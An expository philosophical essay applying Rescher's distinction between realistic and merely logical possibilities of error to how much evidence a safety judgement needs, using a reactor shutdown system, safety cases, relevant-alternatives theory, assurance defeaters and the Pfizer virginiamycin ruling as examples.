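# Realistic and merely logical possibility of error: how much evidence a judgement of safety needs

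## What a judgement of safety has to rule out

A conclusion based on evidence can nearly always turn out to be wrong, because it usually covers more than the evidence does. Philosophers have long disagreed about which possible errors a person must rule out before accepting a conclusion. Nicholas Rescher held that a person who claims to know something must rule out the realistic possibilities of error but not the merely logical ones. In *Epistemic Principles*, Rescher (2017) distinguished absolute certainty, which is beyond any possible doubt, from effective certainty, which is beyond any reasonable doubt, and held that knowledge requires only effective certainty.

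Engineers, inspectors and regulators face a practical form of the same problem when they decide whether a machine or plant is safe. They have limited evidence and could always collect more, but at some point they have to decide. Rescher wrote about knowledge and risk in general, so applying his distinction to the testing of safety equipment extends it. It is an open question whether anyone can use the extended version to determine how much testing is enough. The answer depends partly on what a person claims by calling something safe.

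### Acceptable risk and sufficient assurance

Strictly, safety is freedom from accidents and losses. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, a paper on the safety of software systems, point out that no system in service meets this definition, because any of them might have an accident tomorrow. Nobody can correctly call a system free of accidents until it is retired. In practice "safe" therefore means acceptably free of accidents, and what people find acceptable differs between periods, industries, countries and individuals.

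Holloway and Johnson add that the designers, operators and regulators of a system on which lives depend should have the required level of confidence that it is acceptably safe. A judgement of safety therefore depends on both how much risk is acceptable and how sure one must be that the risk is no higher than that. Among 21 basic questions for their field, Holloway and Johnson list separately how to determine the desired level of safety and what level of confidence in safety is required.

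In a judgement of safety, confidence has to mean support from evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* distinguishes psychological certainty, which is an attitude, from epistemic certainty, which depends on a person's evidence. An inspector can feel sure that a valve works without any reason to think so, and that feeling is not evidence that it works.

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, draw a related distinction between setting a threshold for "safe enough" and claiming that a system meets it. In their example, one person calls a lift safe enough because its steel cables are a hundred times stronger than any load requires. Another replies that nobody should call a lift safe unless its cables are a thousand times stronger. The two may agree on every measurement of the cables and still disagree about the threshold, which is a value judgement. The claim that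 the cables reach a given strength is descriptive, and tests can support it or count against it. Kaas and Habli concede that the distinction is harder to maintain in practice, since two people can read the same evidence and disagree about whether it suffices. People therefore also have to choose how much assurance to demand, and they cannot settle that by measuring the machine.

Suppose a chemical plant has a reactor in which the pressure can run out of control. When the pressure passes a set limit, an automatic shutdown system closes the valve that feeds the reactor. Each time the system has to act is called a demand. The plant's safety rules require the system to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and an assessor has to decide whether it meets that requirement.

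The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a limit on the system's failure probability, the chance that it fails on a single demand. The risk to people nearby also depends on how the system is used. If the pressure passes its limit about once a year, a system that fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 will fail to stop a runaway about once every 1,000 years, on average. In a reactor where the pressure passes the limit every week, the same system would fail to stop one about every 19 years. A judgement of safety therefore has to name the use and the setting, and a plant that changes either one needs a new judgement.

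The assessor has to infer a system's failure probability from how it has behaved, and that record can be misleading by chance. A system that fails twice as often as the rules allow would still get through 1,000 independent demands without a failure about 14% of the time. Statisticians therefore use the test results to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence level, which is how often the procedure gives a correct bound in repeated use. At 95%, a common choice, an assessor who applied the procedure to a great many systems would get a bound that was too low for at most about 5 in every 100 of them. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular shutdown system meets its limit. That probability would also depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests began.

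So the plant has to choose both a limit and a level of confidence that the system meets it, and can set the two separately. The plant could keep the limit at 1 in 1,000 and require 99% confidence, or tighten the limit to 1 in 10,000 and accept less confidence.

An assessor normally sees more than test numbers. In many industries the operator has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Kaas and Habli trace the practice to major accidents and to changes in how industries were run. Regulators had previously relied on fixed technical requirements, which encouraged companies to tick boxes and fell behind new technology. A safety case makes the operator responsible for showing that it understands the plant's own risks. For the shutdown system, it might argue that the sensor detects high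 pressure, that the controller responds to the sensor and that the valve closes when the controller signals it. Test results, inspection reports and design calculations would support each claim.

### Three kinds of possibility

The conclusion could be false even if all of this evidence is sound. How much this should worry the assessor depends on what "could" means, and the word has at least three relevant senses.

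Something is logically possible if its description does not contradict itself. This rules out a married bachelor but allows absurd events, such as a steel valve turning to water just as the shutdown signal arrives.

Physical possibility is narrower than logical possibility because it includes only events that the laws of nature allow. Those laws rule out the valve turning to water, but not a meteorite striking the controller just as the pressure passes its limit.

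A possibility of error is realistic when something specific to the case gives reason to take it seriously. Suppose inspectors opened the feed valve last spring and found resin on its stem. Resin can make a valve stick, so the assessor has reason to consider that this one may fail to close.

A meteorite strike is physically possible, but nothing about this plant suggests that one is coming. For the purposes of Rescher's distinction, such an error is therefore a merely logical possibility, meaning that the conclusion could be false without contradicting the evidence, but there are no grounds for thinking it is. A realistic possibility of error does have such grounds, though it need not be likely. The resin may turn out to be harmless on almost every demand, and the assessor would still have had reason to look into it.

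An assessor who sets the meteorite aside relies on a view about knowledge called fallibilism. Stephen Hetherington, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, defines it as the thesis that no belief ever has conclusive justification, so some room for rational doubt always remains. This does not imply that all beliefs are false, or that any particular one is. Most philosophers who accept the thesis also hold that people know a great many things. Together, the two claims imply that one can know something on evidence that does not guarantee it, and this is the form of fallibilism that matters for safety. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, a woman looks at her hands and thereby knows that she has hands, although it is logically possible to have exactly that visual experience without having any. Sceptics accept that the evidence falls short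 of a guarantee and conclude that she does not know.

Rescher, a fallibilist, wrote in *Fallibilism* (1998) that knowledge in natural science is always provisional, which does not make it unavailable. Kaas and Habli take the same view of safety. On their account, a safety claim backed by a good safety case is fallible knowledge, provided that people came to believe it through a process that reliably leads to true beliefs, such as reading and understanding the test results. Such a claim will still sometimes be false.

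### What the two standards ask of the assessor

Under the logical standard, one may accept a conclusion only if the evidence excludes every logically possible error. An assessor who applies this standard cannot yet accept that the shutdown system is safe, even if it has passed every test so far. More tests will not help, because however many times the valve has closed, it may stay open on the next demand. The reason goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, whose argument Hetherington sets out in two steps. First, past observations are not observations of the future. Second, reason alone cannot show that the future will resemble the past, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the world is about to change.

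Test results cannot meet the logical standard, even though the plant's requirement is weaker than a promise that the system will never fail. A system with a failure probability well above 1 in 1,000 still has some chance, however small, of passing any finite number of tests in a row. A perfect record is therefore always logically compatible with a system that violates the requirement.

Hume's argument does not apply when someone has observed every instance. For the shutdown system, that means every demand it will ever face, and that record is complete only when the plant scraps the system. The logical standard would therefore permit a verdict on whether the system had ever failed only once nobody needed it.

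An assessor who asks for a proof instead of tests will still depend on fallible evidence. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a control program meets its specification, and if the premises of the proof are true, its conclusion must be true as well. But the premises include claims about the physical plant, such as that the sensor responds to pressure as the specification assumes. Hetherington illustrates the difficulty with a man who validly infers that he is alive from his false belief that he is a living, breathing Superman. A proof about the program can remove many errors, but the assessor still needs ordinary, fallible evidence that the program's description of the plant is right. In *Inductive Fallibilism*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that it is a mistake to treat the fallibility of such evidence as a challenge to try harder, because every scheme for getting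 round it must fail.

Under the realistic standard, an assessor may accept a conclusion once the evidence excludes every realistic possibility of error. Rescher defended this standard for knowledge in general by appeal to what people promise when they claim to know something. The standard lets the assessor ignore the meteorite and the valve that turns to water, which leaves a list of possible errors that the assessor might be able to finish checking. To finish, though, the assessor has to say which errors count as realistic, how improbable an error must be to be ignored, and which errors the tests would have caught.

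The resin on the valve plainly belongs on the list. If the inspectors had found no resin, but a valve of the same make had stuck at another plant that handles a different chemical, assessors would disagree about whether that was a reason specific to this case. One would say that the relevant fact is the make of valve, and another that it is the chemical. Until they settled the point, they could not tell from the realistic standard whether they had finished.

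Some errors are very improbable even though the facts of the case give a reason to consider them. For example, the plant may stand in a region with a record of earthquakes, where geologists estimate a tiny chance of one strong enough to jam the valve. To set this possibility aside, the assessor needs a probability below which to treat a possible harm as if it could not happen. The evidence gives the chance of such an earthquake but not this cut-off, which the assessor has to set by judging what is at stake.

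Suppose that in each test an engineer sent a false high-pressure signal to the controller and watched the valve close. The signal bypassed the sensor, so if the pipe connecting the sensor to the reactor were clogged, the system would miss a real rise in pressure but still pass every test. Passing many such tests is good evidence against errors that would have caused a failure, but no number of passes is evidence against a clogged pipe.

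Finally, an assessor who has answered all of this carefully can still have misread a drawing, or assumed that two parts fail independently when both draw on the same power supply. Hetherington's list of common sources of error begins with people misjudging the strength of their own evidence, and Kaas and Habli note that researchers have documented fallacious reasoning in safety cases. More tests of the same kind may do little to remove doubt about the assessor's reasoning, because the assessor would interpret their results with the same argument.

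## Why Rescher asks only for realistic possibilities to be excluded

Rescher (2003), in *Epistemology*, defended the realistic standard against sceptics, who deny that anyone can know what the world is like. He agreed with them that people may claim to know only what is certain, and that evidence about the world never guarantees a conclusion. But he thought that sceptics demand a kind of certainty that is not part of the ordinary idea of knowledge, and that people who insisted on it would miss every truth they could otherwise learn.

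### The "No Certainty" argument

The sceptic's argument starts from the evidential gap, which is the difference between what a person's evidence establishes and the larger content of the claim it supports. In one of Rescher's examples, a milkman leaves the usual bottle of white liquid on a doorstep, and the householder calls it milk. In another, someone sees a small white cylinder beside a blackboard and calls it chalk. Both claims imply a good deal about the substance's chemical composition, where it came from and how it would behave under pressure, but a glance reveals almost none of this.

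A sceptic fills the gap with a story in which the evidence is just as it is and the claim is false. Perhaps life is a dream, or a powerful scientist is feeding people false experiences. Perhaps the next person to jump off the Empire State Building will float gently upwards. Rescher set out the resulting argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who claims to know something claims that it is absolutely certain.
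2. Claims about objective fact always go beyond the evidence for them, so they never reach absolute certainty.
3. Therefore, nobody's claims about objective fact amount to knowledge.

Rescher accepted that factual claims go beyond the evidence, but rejected the premise about absolute certainty. The philosopher Keith Lehrer had proposed a theory of knowledge without certainty, which also blocks the argument. Rescher thought this gave up too much, because people who say they know something ordinarily do mean that it is certain. He kept the word "certain" but disputed what the sceptic takes it to mean. On his account, to call a claim certain is to say that it is as certain as a claim of that sort could reasonably be. He later called this "effective certainty" in *Epistemic Principles*.

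He also distinguished when a person may make a claim from whether the claim is true. Someone can have good justification for believing something false, or for regarding something as certain when it is not. So a person may properly say "I know" while the evidential gap remains open. But Rescher also held that people can know only what is true, so if the claim turns out to be false, the person did not know it. Suppose an assessor has excellent evidence that a shutdown system meets its limit, and the system later proves to have been defective all along. On this account, the assessor was right to claim to know that the system met its limit, but did not know it.

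Rescher described sufficient evidence in several ways. In some passages it has to exclude any "real or genuine possibility of error". In others it has to be as good as anyone could reasonably ask for, or the claimant must have taken all due care, or further evidence must be superfluous. He treated these descriptions as equivalent, but evidence can meet one without meeting another. An inspector who has used every instrument available to her may have done all that anyone could reasonably ask and still have a definite reason to suspect the valve. Her evidence may then be too weak to show that the system is safe. The realistic standard requires evidence to exclude real possibilities of error, which is more demanding in a case like hers.

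### Reasons specific to the case

Rescher proposed that a possibility of error is real, rather than conjectural, only if it is specific to the case and does not rest on general principles alone. To claim knowledge, a person has to rule out only the considerations in the particular case that count against the claim. Demons and uncannily lifelike dreams are not real possibilities in this sense, and he held that the general presumptions people reason by are enough to set them aside.

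Rescher gave little direct argument for the test, but one is easy to supply. The principle that anyone's senses can deceive them applies to every observation, so it gives no more reason to doubt that the valve closed than to doubt that there is a valve at all. A consideration that counts equally against every claim cannot help anyone decide which claims to accept.

Rescher sometimes used another measure, how far-fetched a possibility is. He refused to call any hypothesis on which the world has no rocks a real possibility, because so much else we believe would have to be false too. The two measures give the same result for demons but may differ for ordinary faults. A hairline crack in a new valve is not far-fetched, even if nothing about this particular valve suggests one. Whether the crack passes the case-specific test depends on whether the rate of cracks in valves of that make counts as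 a fact about the case.

His remarks on science suggest that such general facts should sometimes count. In the same book he called it "realistically possible" for a scientist to follow every accepted rule of inquiry and still reach a false result. He gave two reasons, neither specific to a particular theory. The evidence for a scientific theory is always incomplete, and past experience leads one to expect that later researchers will abandon many present beliefs. If such reasons can make error realistic, then "specific to the case" has to cover facts about the class a case belongs to, such as how often conclusions of that kind have failed. Rescher did not say how wide the class may be, but if it included every human belief, the sceptic's general doubts would count again.

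*Epistemic Principles* uses an imaginary dialogue about a pen to illustrate where reasonable doubt ends. One speaker says that an object is a pen, and the other asks how he can be sure it is not a trick done with mirrors. He replies that he brought it in himself two hours ago, has had it in his pocket and has used it. The questioner suggests that a trickster might have swapped it for a clever substitute. The speaker answers that nobody else has been there and that he has been writing with it. Finally the questioner asks whether a wicked demon like Descartes's might have deceived him about all of this. Rescher printed the speaker's answer as a row of question marks and exclamation marks.

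The speaker answers the points about mirrors and the trickster with evidence, even though the questioner has given no grounds for suspecting either. Under a strict reading of the case-specific test, he could have declined to answer. The demon is different because it could have fabricated any evidence the speaker produced, so no evidence could rule it out. Rescher concluded that nobody can reasonably demand the removal of an obstacle that cannot in principle be removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* draws a similar contrast between two films. The hero of *The Truman Show* can find out that his town is a television set, but there may be no way to settle a doubt modelled on *The Matrix*, in which a computer generates everything people experience.

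The pen dialogue therefore justifies dismissing fewer doubts than Rescher's test allows. It gives a reason to dismiss doubts that nothing could settle, but a doubt about a meteorite striking the plant's controller could be settled. Astronomers could watch for the meteorite, and the operator could move the controller into a bunker. To dismiss that doubt, an assessor also needs the claim that a possibility does not count unless something in the case gives grounds for it, and the dialogue does not establish that.

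Rescher also argued that such an exchange can stop once any further justification would be less plausible than the claim itself. The speaker is already surer of the pen than he could be of any premise for proving that there are no demons. This stopping point can move, however. Rescher conceded in a note that the line between realistic and far-fetched errors depends partly on what people know at the time. Before anyone knew that resin can make a valve stick, inspectors who found resin on a valve stem would have had no reason to worry.

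Much of this has a precedent in the work of Charles Sanders Peirce, the nineteenth-century American philosopher on whom Rescher wrote a book. Peirce thought that nobody can be absolutely sure of anything. Yet in 1868 he told philosophers not to pretend to doubt what they do not doubt in their hearts. He thought real doubt needs a positive reason, just as belief does.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin applied a similar rule to everyday claims in "Other Minds" (1946), a paper that Rescher cites. In Austin's example, a person identifies a goldfinch by its red head. A critic who says that this is not enough must have a specific shortcoming in mind, for instance that woodpeckers also have red heads. Austin wrote that "enough is enough" and does not mean everything, so the birdwatcher ordinarily need not show that the goldfinch is not stuffed.

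Effective certainty also resembles the older idea of moral certainty, meaning certainty sufficient for the conduct of life. Descartes explained it in his *Principles of Philosophy* in the 1640s with the example of people who have never been to Rome but do not doubt that it is a city in Italy, although everyone who told them so could have been deceiving them. Nineteenth-century American judges used the same phrase to explain proof beyond reasonable doubt to juries.

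### "I know it, but I might be mistaken"

Suppose that an assessor writes, "We know that the shutdown system meets its limit, but it might not." The operator would not know whether to rely on the report. Rescher supported his view by arguing that saying such a sentence defeats its own purpose, though the sentence is not a logical contradiction. Saying "I know" gives the listener an assurance, and adding "but I might be mistaken" takes it back. He referred to Austin, who had compared "I know" with "I promise". "I promise to come, but I may not" fails in much the same way.

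The failure shows how strong an assurance people give when they claim to know something. Rescher denied that it shows anything more. In particular, he denied that it shows knowledge claims can never turn out to be wrong. If "might" expresses a merely logical possibility, the assessor can add the remark without taking anything back, because the assurance covers realistic possibilities such as a stuck valve or a faulty sensor, not merely logical ones such as demons.

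People can also admit to being fallible in general without withdrawing any particular claim. In *The Ways of Error*, the opening chapter of *Error* (2007), Rescher wrote that people must recognise that much of what they take to be knowledge is error. But they cannot coherently pick out one of their present beliefs and call it mistaken. An engineer may therefore stand by each of the hundred statements in a report and still expect a few of them to be wrong.

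How the sentence sounds cannot settle the dispute by itself, because other philosophers have drawn the opposite conclusion from it. Norton (2025) discusses David Lewis, who in "Elusive Knowledge" (1996) considered the remark that a man knows something, yet has not eliminated all possible sources of error. Lewis thought it sounded wrong because knowledge requires a person to eliminate every possibility of error. He then exempted the possibilities that a person may properly ignore, such as a demon who has made his cat invisible, and gave eight rules for identifying them. In practice this brings him close to Rescher, since both would let an assessor ignore the demon and have to explain which other possibilities the assessor may ignore.

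### Accepting falsehoods and missing truths

Rescher also argued from the disadvantages of excessive caution. A person can go wrong by accepting what she should have rejected or by rejecting what she should have accepted. He described three attitudes to these errors. Risk avoiders take no chances, so they rarely accept a falsehood but miss many truths. Risk seekers expect things to turn out well, so they miss few truths but accept many falsehoods. Risk calculators take a chance when the likely gain justifies it, though some are cautious by inclination and others daring.

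The sceptic avoids risk in matters of belief by accepting nothing, and so never accepts a falsehood. Rescher replied that it is unfair to count the falsehoods the sceptic avoids without also counting the truths he misses. In *The Ways of Error*, Rescher drew this trade-off as a curve. A person at one end accepts no falsehoods but also no truths, while a person at the other accepts nearly all the truths but also many falsehoods. Every workable method of inquiry lies somewhere on the curve, and none reaches the ideal of accepting all the truths and no falsehoods.

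Rescher connected this with a nineteenth-century quarrel between W. K. Clifford, who thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, and William James, who answered that worse things can happen to a person than being duped. Rescher sided with James insofar as he treated ignorance as a real loss. He compared inquirers to car manufacturers, who could go on adding safety devices until cars were as large, expensive and cumbersome as buses. Inquirers could likewise go on adding checks for another week or another decade. Each extra check might prevent a mistake, but it would also delay or prevent the discovery of many truths.

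For a safety assessor, the corresponding mistakes are approving a system that fails to meet its limit and rejecting one that meets it. These mistakes are seldom equally serious. Suppose that 1,000 plants each submit a shutdown system, and that 950 of the systems meet the limit and 50 do not. A lenient assessor wrongly approves 20 systems and wrongly rejects 10, making 30 mistakes. A strict assessor wrongly approves only 2 but wrongly rejects 90, making 92 mistakes. If all mistakes were equally harmful, the lenient assessor would do much better. But if a wrong rejection does 1 unit of harm and a wrong approval does 10, the lenient assessor's mistakes do 210 units of harm and the strict assessor's do 110. The strict policy does less harm whenever a wrong approval is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

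Rescher's advice to minimise misfortunes overall therefore has to mean weighing them as well as counting them, and he accepted this. *Epistemology* treats the balance between safety and information as ultimately a question of values, and *The Ways of Error* distinguishes how far off the mark an error is from how serious its consequences are. In that chapter he also wrote that using a device that then malfunctions is usually not an error, unless the user could or should have foreseen the malfunction, or so much was at stake that even a probability of it was too great a risk. For a reactor, the golden mean he recommended may thus lie very close to the cautious end. His argument about minimising misfortunes does defeat the logical standard, under which the assessor would reject all 950 good systems. But the assessor cannot use it to choose another point on the curve until someone has decided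 how bad each kind of mistake is.

### What ordinary usage can settle

Rescher relied heavily on how people actually use the word "know". He argued that a sceptic who wants to discuss knowledge must use the concept as it exists in the language, not a stricter one of his own. If no claim could ever meet the sceptic's standard, Rescher thought that was "too bad for the standard". Similarly, setting a standard for dogs that excluded chihuahuas as too small would not show that chihuahuas are not dogs.

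This has some force. Lecture notes on Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* from the University of California, Davis, similarly argue that nobody has to concede a standard the sceptic merely asserts. A sceptic who tries to defend the standard and claims to have shown that nobody can meet it is also in an awkward position, because he then seems to know something.

The appeal to usage does not answer some sceptics. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) points out that some forms of scepticism demand only good reasoning, not certainty beyond all logically possible doubt. A sceptic about induction may ask why a thousand successful tests give any reason to expect the valve to close next time. Telling him that knowledge does not require absolute certainty does not answer him, since he never claimed that it did. A. C. Grayling, in *Scepticism and Justification*, likewise denies that one can rebut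 scepticism by starting from confidence in standard practices and requiring the sceptic to give a special reason for doubt.

Rescher replied to the thoroughgoing sceptic that if no factual claim has better support than another, then "More than three people are currently living in China" is no better supported than the claim that North America has fewer than three cars. Although this does not prove that induction is reliable, it does mean that an assessor who agreed with the sceptic could not prefer a valve that had closed 1,000 times to one that had stuck 1,000 times, and so would have no use for any standard of evidence.

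Barry Stroud raised a subtler difficulty in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism* (1984). His target was Austin, but the objection applies equally to Rescher. Stroud imagined wartime volunteers who learn to identify aircraft from a simple manual, which says that any plane with a certain set of features is of type F. A careful spotter sees a plane with those features and reports that she knows it is an F. Unknown to her, another type, G, has the same features. The manual omits G because it is rare and including it would have made the training too complicated. The spotter's report is perfectly proper by the standards of her job. Yet someone who knows about the G planes will say that she does not know that the plane is an F, even if it is one.

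Stroud concluded that the conditions under which people may reasonably say "I know" can differ from the conditions under which they do know. Practical convenience shapes what people say, and there were good practical reasons to keep the manual short. So perhaps nobody ordinarily mentions demons or dreams simply because it would be tiresome. An inspection manual could leave out a rare fault for similar reasons, and every inspector in the industry could then follow accepted practice and overlook the fault.

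Rescher could have replied, because he too separated the grounds on which people may make a claim from the conditions for its truth. He could say that the spotter was right to claim knowledge but did not have it. He could add that, unlike the demon, the G planes exist and the manual's writers knew about them, so the possibility she overlooked was never merely logical.

This reply preserves the distinction between real and conjectural errors, but it weakens the appeal to usage. If a whole profession can follow its own rules and still ignore a real possibility of error, then we can't tell from how its members speak whether their evidence is adequate. We can learn from usage that "know" does not require a guarantee, but we have to examine the planes to find out whether the manual has left one out.

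### Reasons for believing and reasons for acting

A different objection to the argument from costs is that the costs of refusing to believe something may give people reasons to act without giving them reasons to believe it. Each day that the reactor stands idle costs the operator money, which is a reason to finish the assessment quickly, but it does not make the valve more likely to close.

An old argument, which Rescher traced from ancient Greece to Hume and James, holds that nobody can live as a sceptic, because people have to act and rational action requires beliefs. Rescher thought a sceptic could escape this argument by behaving as everyone else does while denying that anyone is justified in holding the beliefs behind the behaviour. The sceptic could also claim that probability alone is enough to guide life. Similarly, a regulator might license a plant because the expected benefits outweigh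 the risks, without accepting that the plant's shutdown system is safe.

Rescher therefore argued from a loss within inquiry itself, a missed truth rather than lost production. People who want to find out about the world have to accept some answers on evidence that falls short of a guarantee, because anyone who accepts no answers is certain not to get what they want. The argument applies only to people who want answers, as an assessor clearly does.

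Even so, it justifies a general willingness to accept conclusions on imperfect evidence, but does not show that the evidence for any one conclusion is good enough. Rescher's best defence uses the distinction he draws elsewhere in the book between acceptance, which is a matter of choice, and belief, which is involuntary. An assessor can choose a rule for accepting conclusions by considering the consequences of both kinds of mistake, and then judge by the evidence alone whether a given conclusion satisfies the rule. The harm a failure would do may properly affect how many tests she requires, but it must not affect how she reads the results.

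The same evidence can therefore be enough for one purpose and too little for another. A few dozen successful trials might be enough to accept that a garden pump will switch itself off, but not that a reactor's feed valve will close. Rescher's wording allows for this, since he asked only that a claim be as certain as claims of its sort need to be. But the meaning of the word "know" therefore doesn't determine how much evidence is required.

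### Whether evidence alone can dispose of the demon

Norton offers a reason for setting deceiver hypotheses aside that doesn't depend on usage or costs. Sceptics construct their stories so that everything looks exactly as it would in an ordinary world. Norton argues that people therefore have massive evidence that the world is as it seems, and no evidence for demons, brains in vats or a computer simulation. Anyone who follows Hume's maxim that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence" will believe very firmly in the ordinary world.

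This avoids the need to agree on what "know" means. Norton argues that people can check truth only through the evidence, so he would either drop the requirement that knowledge be true or stop treating knowledge as a central concept. In his parable, a ruler builds a library for works whose truth is beyond doubt, and a year later its shelves are empty. Meanwhile the scholars have secretly filled a second library with works that are merely well justified, and it serves the country for generations. A safety assessor likewise has to rely on claims that are well justified but not beyond doubt.

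A sceptic can still question whether the evidence favours the ordinary world. If a demon would produce exactly the experiences that an ordinary world would, those experiences are equally probable on both hypotheses. By Bayes's theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities on each hypothesis. Here that ratio is 1. Someone who began by thinking the ordinary world a million times as probable as the demon will still think so after a lifetime of observation, and someone who began at even odds will stay there. On this reckoning, any reason to think the demon improbable must precede the evidence.

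Norton has an answer, because he thinks no single set of rules governs all inductive reasoning. In his theory, facts about a subject determine what the evidence in that subject supports, and nothing known about the world makes ordinary experience a sign of demons. The sceptic will object that this assumes the facts in dispute, so Norton's reason will not persuade a sceptic who accepts no facts about the world. It is still better than an appeal to usage for anyone who accepts some, as every engineer does.

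For safety testing, the difficulty about equal probabilities matters more than the demon. It explains why a test that bypasses the sensor gives no evidence about a clogged pipe, since the test is equally likely to succeed whether or not the pipe is clogged. The assessor could truthfully report no evidence of a clog, but the report would be worth very little. Unlike the demon, though, a clog is something an engineer can look for by opening the pipe.

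The absence of evidence for such an error is a good reason to dismiss it only if someone has looked where the evidence would probably be. Rescher's test needs the same condition, because an assessor who inspects little will find few case-specific reasons to suspect an error. The inspectors had grounds to suspect the feed valve only because they had opened it and found the resin.

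## Sorting the realistic errors from the merely possible ones

An assessor who adopts the realistic standard first lists the ways her conclusion about the shutdown system could be false, then decides which ones she has to investigate. Philosophers, engineers and judges have proposed different ways of making that decision. They agree that she need not investigate the possibility of a deceiving demon, but they disagree about some ordinary faults, mainly because they treat gaps in the evidence differently.

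### Reasons for doubt and relevant alternatives

Under Rescher's test, the assessor investigates a possible error if a fact about this plant, such as the resin on the valve stem, gives her reason to suspect it. Otherwise she strikes it off the list. The test is simple, and she can record her reason for each decision for others to check.

As with the clogged pipe, however, finding no sign of trouble means little if nobody has looked for it. Suppose engineers have tested the system only while the reactor was running steadily, and never during start-up, when the controller runs a different part of its program. Nothing suggests a fault in that part, so the assessor would dismiss a start-up failure as merely possible.

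The relevant-alternatives theory of knowledge handles this case better. On this theory, a person knows something only if her evidence excludes the relevant alternatives to it, and an alternative can be relevant even if she has no grounds to suspect it. Fred Dretske, in "Epistemic Operators" (1970), described a visitor to a zoo who sees striped animals in the zebra pen. In an ordinary zoo, the visitor knows that they are zebras even though he could not tell them from cleverly disguised mules, because disguised mules are not a relevant alternative there.

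Alvin Goldman, in "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge" (1976), showed how the surroundings can change whether an error is realistic or merely possible. A man driving through the country looks at a barn and believes it is one. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look just like barns from the road. Goldman concluded that the driver does not know he is looking at a barn, even though he is.

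Something similar could happen at the plant. Suppose a supplier has unknowingly mixed weak springs, which fail only in cold weather, into a batch of valves. The plant's valve has a sound spring, but engineers have tested it only in summer, when a weak one would have passed too. By Goldman's reasoning, the assessor does not know that the valve will close in January. Under Rescher's test, she would have no reason even to consider the springs.

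An assessor who follows the relevant-alternatives theory asks what else could be true at a plant like this one, and whether her evidence would be different if it were. This handles the untested start-up well, because every reactor has to start up and tests during steady running do not rule out a failure during start-up. But she may not know the facts that make an alternative relevant. Goldman's driver cannot work out by reasoning that the district is full of fake barns. Dretske later held that relevance depends on which possibilities actually exist in a situation, whatever people believe about them. The theory can therefore explain afterwards why an assessor did not know that the valve would close, but she cannot always use it beforehand to find out what to check.

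David Lewis's rules for ignoring possibilities depend partly on the people in the conversation. Under one rule, nobody can properly ignore a possibility while attending to it. This explains why talk of demons makes people reluctant to claim knowledge, but the rule would not work in a safety review, because any committee member could reopen a verdict by mentioning such a possibility. Lewis's view that people may properly ignore fewer possibilities when a mistake would be especially disastrous is more useful to an assessor.

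Dretske also concluded, though many philosophers disagree, that the visitor can know the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not disguised mules, even though the first implies the second. Whether or not he was right about knowledge, his view offers a useful warning to anyone who reads a safety report. Suppose the assessor sets sabotage aside and concludes that the system will work. A year later, a manager cites her report as evidence that nobody had tampered with the controller. Her conclusion does imply that nobody had disabled it, but she never looked for tampering, so her report is no evidence that there was none.

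### Searching for doubts

Engineers have proposed a criterion that requires the assessor to look for reasons to doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) applies indefeasibility, a criterion from epistemology, to assurance cases, which resemble safety cases but may also support claims about other properties, such as security. A conclusion is indefeasible if people have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may remain, provided people have examined them and consciously decided what to do about them.

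Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a consideration that could undermine a claim or the support for it. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a log showing that the valve stayed open last March. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the claim and its evidence, as when engineers ran all the tests on last year's version of the control program. The assessor has to answer each defeater by showing through closer analysis that it does no harm, having the engineers change the system, or changing the argument. She also records her search for defeaters, much as engineers keep a log of hazards.

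One way to find defeaters is to insist that the smaller claims in an argument logically imply the larger one. Suppose the safety case argues that the system works because the sensor, the valve and at least one of two controllers will work. The conclusion follows only if nothing else can stop the system. Once the assessor writes that condition down, she has to find evidence for it, and she may see from the wiring diagram that both controllers share a power supply. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe.

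They suggest asking how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its negation. One measure, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim devised, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 0 when the evidence is equally probable either way. Suppose a clean valve closes in 99.9% of tests and a valve fouled with resin closes in 60%. One successful test scores about 0.25 in favour of a clean valve, and ten successes score about 0.99 if the tests are independent. Tests that bypass the sensor score 0 for the claim that the sensor's pipe is clear. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating exact figures and prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high".

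An assessor who follows this advice cannot dismiss a fault merely because she never looked for it. She still has to decide which doubts are credible, and the criterion does not settle that. Bloomfield and Rushby also write that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". If "may" covers every logical possibility, the criterion is the logical standard again, and no safety case has ever met it. If it covers only realistic possibilities, she has to work out when it is realistic to suppose she has missed something.

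### Hypothetical risks in European law

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the European Court of First Instance had to decide how much support a suspected danger needs before a government may act on it. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union had withdrawn permission to use virginiamycin, an antibiotic, as a growth promoter in animal feed. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. The drug company Pfizer challenged the ban, arguing that the authorities had not proved that the risk was real or serious, but the court upheld it.

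The court held that authorities may take a precaution before they have conclusive scientific evidence of a risk, but the data available at the time must adequately support the risk. They may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning one based on suppositions not yet verified scientifically. They also may not aim for zero risk, since nobody can prove scientifically that antibiotics in feed will never do the slightest harm. The judges distinguished a hazard, which is anything that could damage health, from a risk, which depends on how probable the damage is.

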